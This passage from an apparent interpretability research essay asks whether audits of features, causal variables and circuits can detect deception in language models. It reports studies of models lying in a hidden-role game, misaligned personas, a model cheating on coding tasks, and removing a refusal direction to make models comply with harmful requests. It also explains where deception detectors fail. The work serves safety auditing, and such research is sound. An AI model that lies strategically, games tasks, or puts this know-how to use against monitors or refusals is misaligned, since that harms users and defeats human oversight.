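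The descriptions of neurons have also improved. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions and gave them to another model, which could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Token-by-token simulations based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron. The descriptions were most precise for the strongest activations, which the model also depends on most. Still, Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have unrelated functions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. An auditor who knew it only as the Colorado neuron would have no reason to expect that mode. A sparse autoencoder can lack a unit for a rare concept, whereas a list of neurons includes every unit but can omit a rare function from a unit's description.

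Automated descriptions can also miss some of what a neuron does because they are usually based on what makes it fire. The neuron that adds the name "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer had a description of this kind, which did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap therefore also examined what each neuron writes into the model. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this approach more useful.

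They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. This helps someone study how a model recalls a fact it is known to have. It is less helpful for showing that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, since there may be no single neuron whose absence would prove this.

How specific the listed features are also depends on the model. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, neurons in the smaller models represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger model had several. If language models behave the same way, a neuron for viruses in general could help a model recall facts about a specific virus, and the list of neurons would not show which viruses the model can tell apart.

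Most of the evidence also concerns ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire publications, points out that people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Even a perfect dictionary of a transformer's neurons would also not describe its attention layers.

Even so, Arora and colleagues can trace circuits directly through neurons without first training a substitute, which removes one possible source of unfaithfulness. But the circuits can still be too long to read. inneratom-ai counted about 286,000 neurons needed for each token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

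### What an incomplete list can do

An incomplete list of features can still reveal things that nobody was looking for, and so can a model's individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A later section compares the tools that auditors have used to find planted goals.

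Researchers can also measure what a sparse autoencoder leaves out by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model's predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in the LessWrong thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made this damage look smaller by reporting it on a linear scale, on which an increase in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Bushnaq suggested that an autoencoder could miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features and still raise the prediction error by only a fraction of a unit.

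In the replies, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao mostly agreed, but argued for also judging an autoencoder by how well people can explain its features. Neel Nanda said that the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. Nanda's guess seems right for exploration, but the damage matters more for a claim that something is absent, because it shows that the model was using something in the part without labels.

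An auditor can use the leftover error to qualify a claim. For example, the auditor could report that no feature with certain labels exceeded a stated strength on a stated set of prompts, and that the list explained 65% of the variance on those prompts. This claim can be verified, but it is much narrower than "nothing dangerous is there". The auditor might also look for prompts with unusually large error, as a sign that the model is doing something the list does not cover. In the earlier example, though, the activations had an average squared length of 4,000, so an autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance leaves an error of about 1,400 on a typical token. The rare feature at strength 10 would add 100 to that error, an increase of about 7% that could easily pass for ordinary variation.

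## When do a few coarse variables predict what a model does on new inputs?

A researcher can describe a model's computation with a short algorithm instead of listing everything in the model. Each coarse variable in the algorithm summarises many low-level parts of the model. If the description is right, a person can use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs, as they could with the rule "three or more are on" for the invented model with four features. Nobody can check a real model on every input, so researchers test the variables by changing them.

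### Copying a state from one input to another

Suppose a network adds three one-digit numbers, and a researcher thinks that it starts by adding the first two. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, S:

S = x + y

answer = S + z

On (2 + 3) + 4, S is 5 and the answer is 9. The correct answer is only weak evidence for the algorithm, because a network that added 3 + 4 first would also get 9. So the researcher runs the network on (7 + 1) + 5 and copies the activations thought to hold S from that run into the first, changing nothing else. If the network uses this algorithm, S is now 8, z is still 4, and the network should answer 12.

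This is an interchange intervention. The base is the input that receives the copied state, and the source is the input that supplies it. Wrong answers are also informative. If the network still outputs 9, the later layers don't use the copied activations. If it outputs 13, those activations hold the source's whole answer. If it outputs 14, they probably hold only the source's first number, since 7 + 3 + 4 = 14.

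The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's) / (pairs tested)

A pair is one base with one source. On a yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result. Because the score is an average, a network that mishandled only 7 + 1 would still score 0.99 if all sources were equally common, since there are 100 ways to choose the first two digits.

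### Distributed alignment search

The researcher also has to find where the network stores S. Early work looked for a group of neurons that held the variable and nothing else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even in a network with two hidden neurons. The network decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its neurons compute

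h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Take p = 0 and q = 1 as the base, and p = 1 and q = 1 as the source. Copying h₁ from the source ought to turn p into 1 and the answer into yes. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still says no.

The network stores p and q separately, though not in separate neurons. If we plot h₁ against h₂ and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Copying the first new coordinate gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

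Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates should hold the variable. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation.
2. The network runs on a base and a source, and the search rotates both sets of activations at that layer.
3. It copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish.
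4. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to make a match more likely. The network's weights never change.
5. After many pairs, the researcher calculates the IIA.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that had learned to classify two pairs of objects as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With the right rotation, it scored 1.00 in the first layer, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60. A rival algorithm, which only stores the first object until the end, stayed near 0.5. These scores come from the same data used to find the rotation, so by themselves they are weak evidence about new inputs.

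### Why a test on some inputs might bear on others

The addition example has 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source. In the algorithm, the result of an interchange depends only on the source's S, which has 19 possible values, and the base's z, which has 10. If the same is true of the network, 190 tests, one for each combination of these values, would be enough to determine the results for all million pairs.

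Coarse variables save work by treating many low-level states as one value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the mathematical term "fiber" for the set of states with the same value. The states that the network reaches on 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 0 + 5 all belong to the fiber for S = 5. A test on 2 + 3 is also evidence about 1 + 4 if the later layers respond to both states in the same way.

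Using a few coarse variables to predict what a model does on new inputs requires assuming two things. The network must still compute S on those inputs and end up in a state from the right fiber, and its later layers must respond to that state as they did to the tested ones, without using some other route to the answer. This assumption extends Woodward's test for irrelevant detail to inputs that nobody has run. Interchange interventions on familiar inputs cannot establish that these conditions hold, because they only copy states that familiar inputs produce.

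### Predicting when a language model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether coarse variables found on familiar prompts could predict if a model would answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks: working out who receives an object in a short story, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction about Harry Potter. They made prompts unfamiliar by changing details that should not affect the answer, for example by adding typos or replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign. They chose changes that made the model less accurate, such as rephrasing the stories, which reduced its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

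Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses an interchange intervention to predict whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly. In the story task, a prompt might read "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", and the coarse variable is whether the recipient's name came first or second. The researchers copy the state that should hold this variable from the new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then picks the name in the matching position, it has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, and its answer there is probably right.

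They compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) and with a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, the table gives the score of the best version reported.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
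|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Recipient, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price, in lira | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prices, so someone who tested only those would have chosen it, but it did little better than guessing on prices in lira. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 unfamiliar sets, and on average it improved on earlier methods by about 14%.

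This is good evidence that variables the model uses are more reliable than variables that only correlate with success. The advantage was largest where researchers already knew the algorithm. For the exam questions, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on familiar questions (0.810 against 0.785).

Huang and colleagues also found that a higher IIA generally went with better prediction, except when the IIA was close to 1. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. So a variable can pass the interchange test and still be of little use for predicting failures.

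Counterfactual simulation also needs the new prompt. It checks whether the familiar mechanism is at work on that prompt, which suits a monitor that runs alongside a model. It doesn't predict which prompts the mechanism will stop working on, and a decision to release a model depends partly on knowing this.

### Simplified models that stop matching

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) reports less encouraging results for bracket-matching and code-completing networks. One network learned to close 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers compressed the numbers that its second attention layer uses to find the matching bracket, keeping only four dimensions. The compressed network almost always made the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often disagreed with the original on new patterns,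 where the original was still nearly perfect.

The compressed version kept coarse facts, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or an even depth. These were enough for the familiar patterns, but the original used finer distinctions to handle new ones. Something similar happened in networks that completed code, where one attention head seemed to help a network repeat a name from earlier in the program. When the researchers simplified that head, the network agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, the language of its training data, but on as few as 61% in languages it had not seen.

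These results are compatible with the later ones on Llama. Friedman and colleagues mostly kept whatever varied most in the activations, but a feature that varies little can still matter a great deal on new inputs. Huang and colleagues used a better criterion, choosing variables by their effect on the answer. They also predicted only whether an answer was right, which is easier than predicting what the model would say. But both groups selected their coarse description using familiar inputs, so the variables in Llama could also fail on some new ones.

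### A mapping that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations when mapping a network's states to an algorithm's variables, but the general theory of causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm faithfully summarizes a network, doesn't restrict the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, some mapping will align any algorithm with any network that solves the task, so passing the test tells us nothing about which algorithm the network uses. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different states in every layer and that every answer can be produced from some state in every layer.

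The addition example roughly shows why. If every input produces a distinct state, a complicated enough mapping can identify the base as (2 + 3) + 4 and the source as (7 + 1) + 5, compute the algorithm's answer, 12, and select a state that makes the network output "12". The network then passes the test because the mapping has done the arithmetic.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings using small reversible neural networks instead of rotations. On the story task, they used Pythia, a family of open language models, and reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm, though less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

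In another experiment, they trained two networks to compute the same function in different ways. The first used the formula "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" internally, and the second used the equivalent "Q and (P or R)". With rotations, the correct formula scored almost perfectly in each network, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first and 0.65 in the second. With the more powerful mappings, this difference almost disappeared, so an auditor using them could have concluded that either network used either formula.

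A model may store some variables non-linearly. Rotations will miss these, but mappings powerful enough to find them can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how powerful a mapping to allow.

### Restrictions, held-out inputs and untrained networks

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings anyway. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write that they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This makes the restriction reasonable for showing that a variable exists, but less so for showing that one is absent, because a linear search would also fail if the model stored the variable non-linearly. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even linear mappings sometimes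 scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can compute part of the answer themselves.

There are other ways to restrict a mapping. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each coarse variable its own separate set of low-level parts, penalising mappings that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once to expose interactions, though it says these measures only reduce the problem. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the least complex explanation that meets a set threshold for faithfulness. If the mapping counts as part of the explanation, a mapping that does the arithmetic adds to the explanation's complexity.

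A researcher can also test the mapping on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the main story experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. The alignment with the trained model was still perfect, and rotations also did reasonably well on that model. So the mapping for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names.

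How much a held-out test proves depends on what it holds out. In the task with pairs of objects, every test input was a new set of random numbers, yet a powerful mapping scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

An untrained network is a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If an algorithm scores 0.95 on the trained network and 0.90 on the random one, most of the 0.95 can't be attributed to what the network learned in training.

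Searches over rotations also need a random-network control. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on random networks that performed at chance. It could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had more random structure to choose from. Language models also have large hidden layers, so an auditor can't assume that a linear search would score poorly on a random network.

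*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. Comparison with a random network would not have helped anyone decide between the two formulas for P, Q and R. To decide between rival algorithms, the auditor has to score them on the same trained network, under the same restrictions.

### A variable named "intends to deceive"

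Suppose an auditor finds a state in a model and names it "intends to deceive". An interchange intervention can test part of what the name implies. The auditor could record the state while the model lies about sales figures (the source run), then copy it into a run where the model truthfully describes a file (the base run). If the state holds a general intention to deceive, the model should misdescribe the file. If the model starts to talk about sales, the state held that particular lie. If the model still describes the file truthfully, the state does not produce the deception, at least not on its own.

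A good score would show that the state controls whether the model writes falsehoods on prompts like these, but that isn't enough to show that the model intends to mislead. If every lie in the test data follows an instruction to lie, a variable that means "the prompt asks for a lie" would score just as well. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no method can separate if they always change together in the data. The auditor needs prompts on which the candidate variables take different values, such as fiction, where the model writes false sentences without trying to mislead anyone, and true but misleading statements.

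The auditor should also check whether a variable found in the model's state can be split into simpler ones. Geiger and colleagues found a variable in BERT, an older language model from Google, that scored 1.00 and seemed to record whether one word implied another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle". A second search then split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The state held the two words, and the relation between them was the researchers' interpretation. A variable labeled "intention to deceive" might likewise turn out to be a record of who the user is and what they asked. In the network that compared pairs of objects, a similar attempt to split the variable for "these two match" did no better than chance, so its label was justified.

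Even a well-named variable assigns the same value to every intention to deceive. Tests on lies the model was told to tell are evidence about lies it tells unprompted only if the model is in the same kind of state in both cases. When the variable is off, the auditor can conclude that the model isn't in that state, but the model could still be deceiving in another way.

Exceptions are a further difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows a simple algorithm on every input but one. It can be described as using the simple algorithm and making a mistake, or as using a more complicated algorithm without mistakes. They suggest that the simpler description may often be more useful for prediction. But if somebody planted the exception as a trigger, it is dangerous to describe the model as "honest, with one rare error".

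Counterfactual simulation suggests a test that doesn't require examples of deception. An auditor could study how the model produces answers known to be honest, and flag any new answer that does not seem to come from the same mechanism. The test would raise false alarms whenever the model handled an honest question in an unusual way. It would also miss a lie if the model had computed the false answer before the layer where the auditor copies its internal state. The copied state would then carry that answer into the other prompts, and the answer would pass the test.

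## What if deception is not carried by any single feature?

An auditor who looks for a variable named "intends to deceive" assumes that the model has one. A model could deceive people without one, because "deceive" and "feature" belong to different kinds of description.

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Williams and colleagues distinguish it from lying, which is asserting something one does not believe. A footballer's feint deceives without asserting anything. Both definitions refer to a state of mind. The strategic deception that worries safety researchers also depends on what the deceiver expects other people to believe and do. A model trained to say that the sky is green, whoever asks, is not deceiving anyone in this sense. A strategic deceiver would have answered differently if it had expected the lie to fail.

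A description of a model's algorithm covers which activations cause which others, not what the model believes or aims to do. A deception detector measures something in the algorithm and infers an intention from it, but there is no guarantee that each intention corresponds to a single measurable thing.

### How an intention might relate to a mechanism

Deception would be easiest for an auditor to detect if the model's activations were strong along one direction exactly when the model intended to deceive. The detector would then only have to measure that direction. Much of the work on feature lists is done in the hope of finding such a direction for each behavior, and refusal, discussed below, comes close to having one.

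An intention might also be made up of simpler states. To deceive strategically, a model probably needs a representation of its own situation, an estimate of what the user believes, and a goal that a false belief would serve. If people read its written reasoning, it also has to keep the plan out of that reasoning. All of these components have innocent uses. For example, a model that tutors students has to estimate what a student wrongly believes in order to correct it. An auditor could therefore examine every component and find nothing wrong, as with the invented model that needed three features to act harmfully. Even with a perfect detector for each component, the auditor would need to know which combinations amount to deception.

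Or the model might have redundant copies of the same state. For example, it could represent one fact in three slightly different ways and choose between them based on how the question is phrased. An auditor who finds one copy has found a real cause of some lies, since it is active during those lies and removing it stops them. But lies that depend on another copy would continue.

The hardest case is a state that no single part carries. Chess programs are the usual example. Suppose a program scores positions by counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 point and a knight worth 3. It is choosing between two moves:

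- Move A gives up a knight. Depending on the opponent's reply, the program will end up either 2 or 6 points ahead once the exchanges are over.
- Move B wins a pawn. Depending on the reply, the program will end up either 1 point ahead or 4 points behind.

The program scores each move by the reply that would leave the program worst off, so it values A at 2 and B at −4, and plays A. This preference for A comes only from running the search on this position. The counting rule alone would favour B immediately after the move, and the search procedure is the same in every position. A real program may examine millions of positions, and its opponents may say that it likes to sacrifice pieces for an attack. This description can predict its moves well even if no part of the program represents such a preference.

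Daniel Dennett called states of this kind tacit. Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor who sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were something separate. Someone who has seen all of a model's features and circuits and still looks for the deception could be making the same mistake.

However, the chess program does store the numbers 2 and −4 and its chosen move, even though the reasons for that move are scattered over the search. A model that lies must also settle on the false words at some point. But an auditor who finds that the model is about to write "yes" learns little more than they would by waiting for it to do so. To know that the "yes" is a lie, the auditor needs to know some of the reasons the model produced it.

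A tacit state can also have a useful coarse description. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, a pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, and no single cell is a glider, but a person can predict much of what happens by tracking gliders. An intention to deceive could be a pattern of this sort, in which case it would be a coarse variable that no feature list contains.

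The chess program shows that tacit states are possible, but it is weak evidence that language models have them, because a language model probably doesn't contain a literal tree search. A model that reasons in writing for thousands of tokens is more like the chess program. It can reach a decision over many steps, and the activations at any one step need not contain all the reasons for it.

### The cost of checking combinations

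If deception is a combination of features, one could try to test every combination. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A million features give about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At a million tests per second, the pairs would take about six days and the triples about 5,300 years. These times assume one test per combination, on a single prompt and with every feature at a single strength.

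The search becomes much smaller if the auditor knows something about how the features interact. For example, a million individual tests are enough if the features' effects on the behaviour are additive, but in the invented model they were not.

Suppose instead that switching on another feature can never make the model less harmful. The auditor can then switch on all million features at once, and if this causes no harm, every smaller combination is safe too. If it causes harm and a single pair is responsible, the auditor can list the features and look for the shortest stretch from the start of the list that causes harm. Repeated halving finds it in about 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The last feature in that stretch belongs to the pair. Keeping it on and repeating the search finds its partner, for a total of about 40 tests instead of 500 billion.

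Turning up a feature in a language model doesn't always produce the behavior its label suggests. Turning it up too far tends to produce gibberish, and in one experiment described below, turning up "deception features" often made a model reveal what it would otherwise have hidden.

Circuits offer a more realistic way to reduce the testing. If features only combine through direct connections, and each one feeds into 100 others, there are 10⁸ connected pairs and 10¹⁰ chains of three. That is still a lot to test, but testing the pairs is feasible. However, the auditor has to trust that the map of connections is accurate.

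One can also compare a model before and after it started to misbehave, and test only the features that changed. OpenAI researchers used this method to narrow 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates, and then to 10. This leaves far fewer combinations to test, since 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs and 10 form 45. The method requires an earlier version of the model that behaves well and a known kind of misbehaviour to measure.

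### Broad dispositions with a compact handle

Refusal is the best-known candidate for a simple match. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, r, which they scaled to length 1. To remove it, they replaced each activation x with

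x − (x·r)r

which takes away the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest unchanged. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a direction whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

But developers train models specifically to refuse, and a refusal is a fairly uniform act. It would be more surprising to find that a few features control something as broad as bad character. Research on emergent misalignment provides a test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could also lead it to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

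Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
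2. They added each of the top 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned its answers became.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, adjusting the strength of each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

The most powerful of the ten responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Among the models examined, the rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

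This feature sometimes gave a warning before the behavioural tests did. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, but the tests found no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

Even so, no single feature accounted for all of the models' faults. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Each bad dataset gave its model a somewhat different mixture of faults, and no single feature's effects matched any of these mixtures.

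Wang and colleagues also point out that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. When they tried the first step using only the training data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. But they didn't know how well the second step would work without a known misbehaviour to measure, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have.

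The finding also holds for models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that adding single features could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering single features could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

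If models learn about villains before anyone trains them on bad advice, different kinds of bad advice might all activate the same representation of a villain. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. One was trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice, and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training shifted the activations of all three in nearly the same direction. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how much they had in common, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same form.

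Nadaf also looked for this structure in the original model. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the words were the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Adding a small set of directions derived from this difference to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. Removing the directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

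### Other routes to the same behaviour

A direction that can produce a behaviour need not be the only route to it.

Nadaf also removed the same directions from a model that had already become misaligned. Although the model had needed these directions to become misaligned, removing them afterwards eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have other causes, or removal may work less well at that stage, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

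Editing the weights after training worked no better. In one test, Nadaf edited a model so that its layers would no longer write to the directions, but bringing the misalignment back took no larger a dose than in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of the result lay in the part of the activations that the edit was supposed to clear.

The successful removal during training had a drawback too, because it stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice along with the broad misalignment. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. All these measurements come from one model with 14 billion weights.

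Later work also suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that each control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three open models. The categories included harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, and tasks that require a body. In Google's Gemma 2, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

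Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The main difference was how the model worded its refusals. With one direction it stressed that it was not human, and with another it said it was confused. The sparse autoencoder features showed a similar pattern. All the categories shared a core set of features, and many specialised features appeared in only a few categories.

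Removing directions suggested that refusal is more than one thing, because without the direction for safety refusals, the models still often refused for other reasons. Somebody who had only added directions could have missed this. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect. Removing it turned between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, depending on the model. How much of a behaviour a direction controls can therefore depend on how varied the examples used to compute it were, and researchers who study deception often have examples of only one kind of lie.

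### Lies that the deception features missed

The experiments on refusal and misaligned personas don't show that a single feature also controls deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature while models were lying and mostly failed to find one. They adapted a board game in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received a transcript of the earlier rounds, in which it was the hidden leader of one faction and would win if the others elected it president. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. Lying was against the rules, but nobody enforced them.

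All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers ran 2 to 30 trials per model, too few to say much about how often each one lies. Grok 3 had the lowest reported rate, lying in 2 of 10 trials.

In Gemma 2, features with the automatically generated labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Of the features examined, only one for secrecy was reliably active.

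Researchers turned more than 100 hand-picked features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, including those labelled as deception. In this version the factions were snails and slugs, and the model kept claiming to be a snail when it led the slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes stopped the lying, as one would expect if deception were carried by a combination of features. But it also made the text much less coherent, so the model may have become unable to play. Turning up a feature for people falling for tricks could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

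Several explanations fit these results. The labels may be wrong, or they may describe features that activate when the model processes text about deception but need not activate when it deceives. The autoencoders may have missed the relevant feature, or there may be no single feature to find. The prompt also begins with an order to play ruthlessly to win, so, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot say whether models would lie spontaneously. Because of that order, the state behind these lies could also be closer to "play the game well" than to an intention to mislead the user.

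In a second experiment, the researchers gave Llama models 149 prompts that offered an opportunity for insider trading, and compared activations when the model made the trade with those when it refused. They ignored the feature labels and looked at the overall pattern of features, which separated the two groups fairly clearly. This might mean information about deception is present but spread across many features. However, the features that differed most in the smaller model concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may distinguish trading from not trading rather than dishonesty from honesty.

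Lim, Leow and Chia had more success with a cluster of features in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026). A transcoder is a readable substitute for part of a layer, much like the one used to trace the cosine circuit. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that gave Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, a secret word, told it to hide the word, and then asked for it. They traced connections from words such as "private" and "confidential" to the answer, and kept 112 features that could switch the model between hiding the word and revealing it.

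Ten of these features were present in 55% to 95% of the prompts. Turning all ten down made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it. Turning them up was much less reliable, making the model hide the word in only 21% of the cases where it would have revealed it. It also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it would have hidden it. So deception does not simply increase as these features are turned up.

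Two of the ten features, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the most connections to the others. Turning down just these two revealed the word in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. Turning them up hid the word in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%.

This is a good example of using a circuit to decide which pairs to test. But the comparison covers only 29 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten features. It leaves out the 16 that combine one of the two central features with one of the other eight, so it does not show that the two central features have to act together. One of them might produce most of the effect. The researchers also tested the features on the same 100 prompts they had used to choose the top ten, used a single steering strength, and studied only one model.

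The behaviour also differs from deception as philosophers define it. Lim and colleagues count it as deceptive to withhold information because of an explicit instruction, but a model that says it cannot reveal the word need not give anyone a false belief. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information: one hides from regulators the model's ability to write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A detector for concealment might flag all three, but only the first is clearly something a developer should remove.

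The evidence for compact dispositions comes from better experiments, which include random controls and comparisons before and after training, and the main result holds in several models. The evidence that deception is spread out consists largely of failed searches, and a search that relies on labels can fail because the labels are bad. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. A misaligned persona affects answers on many subjects, so it shows up in averages over a few dozen prompts. A strategic lie depends on a particular goal and a particular listener, and the model may produce it using internal states that it also uses when it is being honest.

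The work on refusal suggests a better test for deception. Researchers could collect many unrelated kinds of lies, including some the model told without being instructed to, and compute a direction from all but one kind. They could then remove that direction and see whether the model still tells the kind of lie they left out. If it does, the model can lie without using that direction. If it stops, they would have to check that it can still write fiction and keep a secret, because otherwise they may have removed something much broader than deception.

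## Can a probe detect deception without an account of the mechanism?

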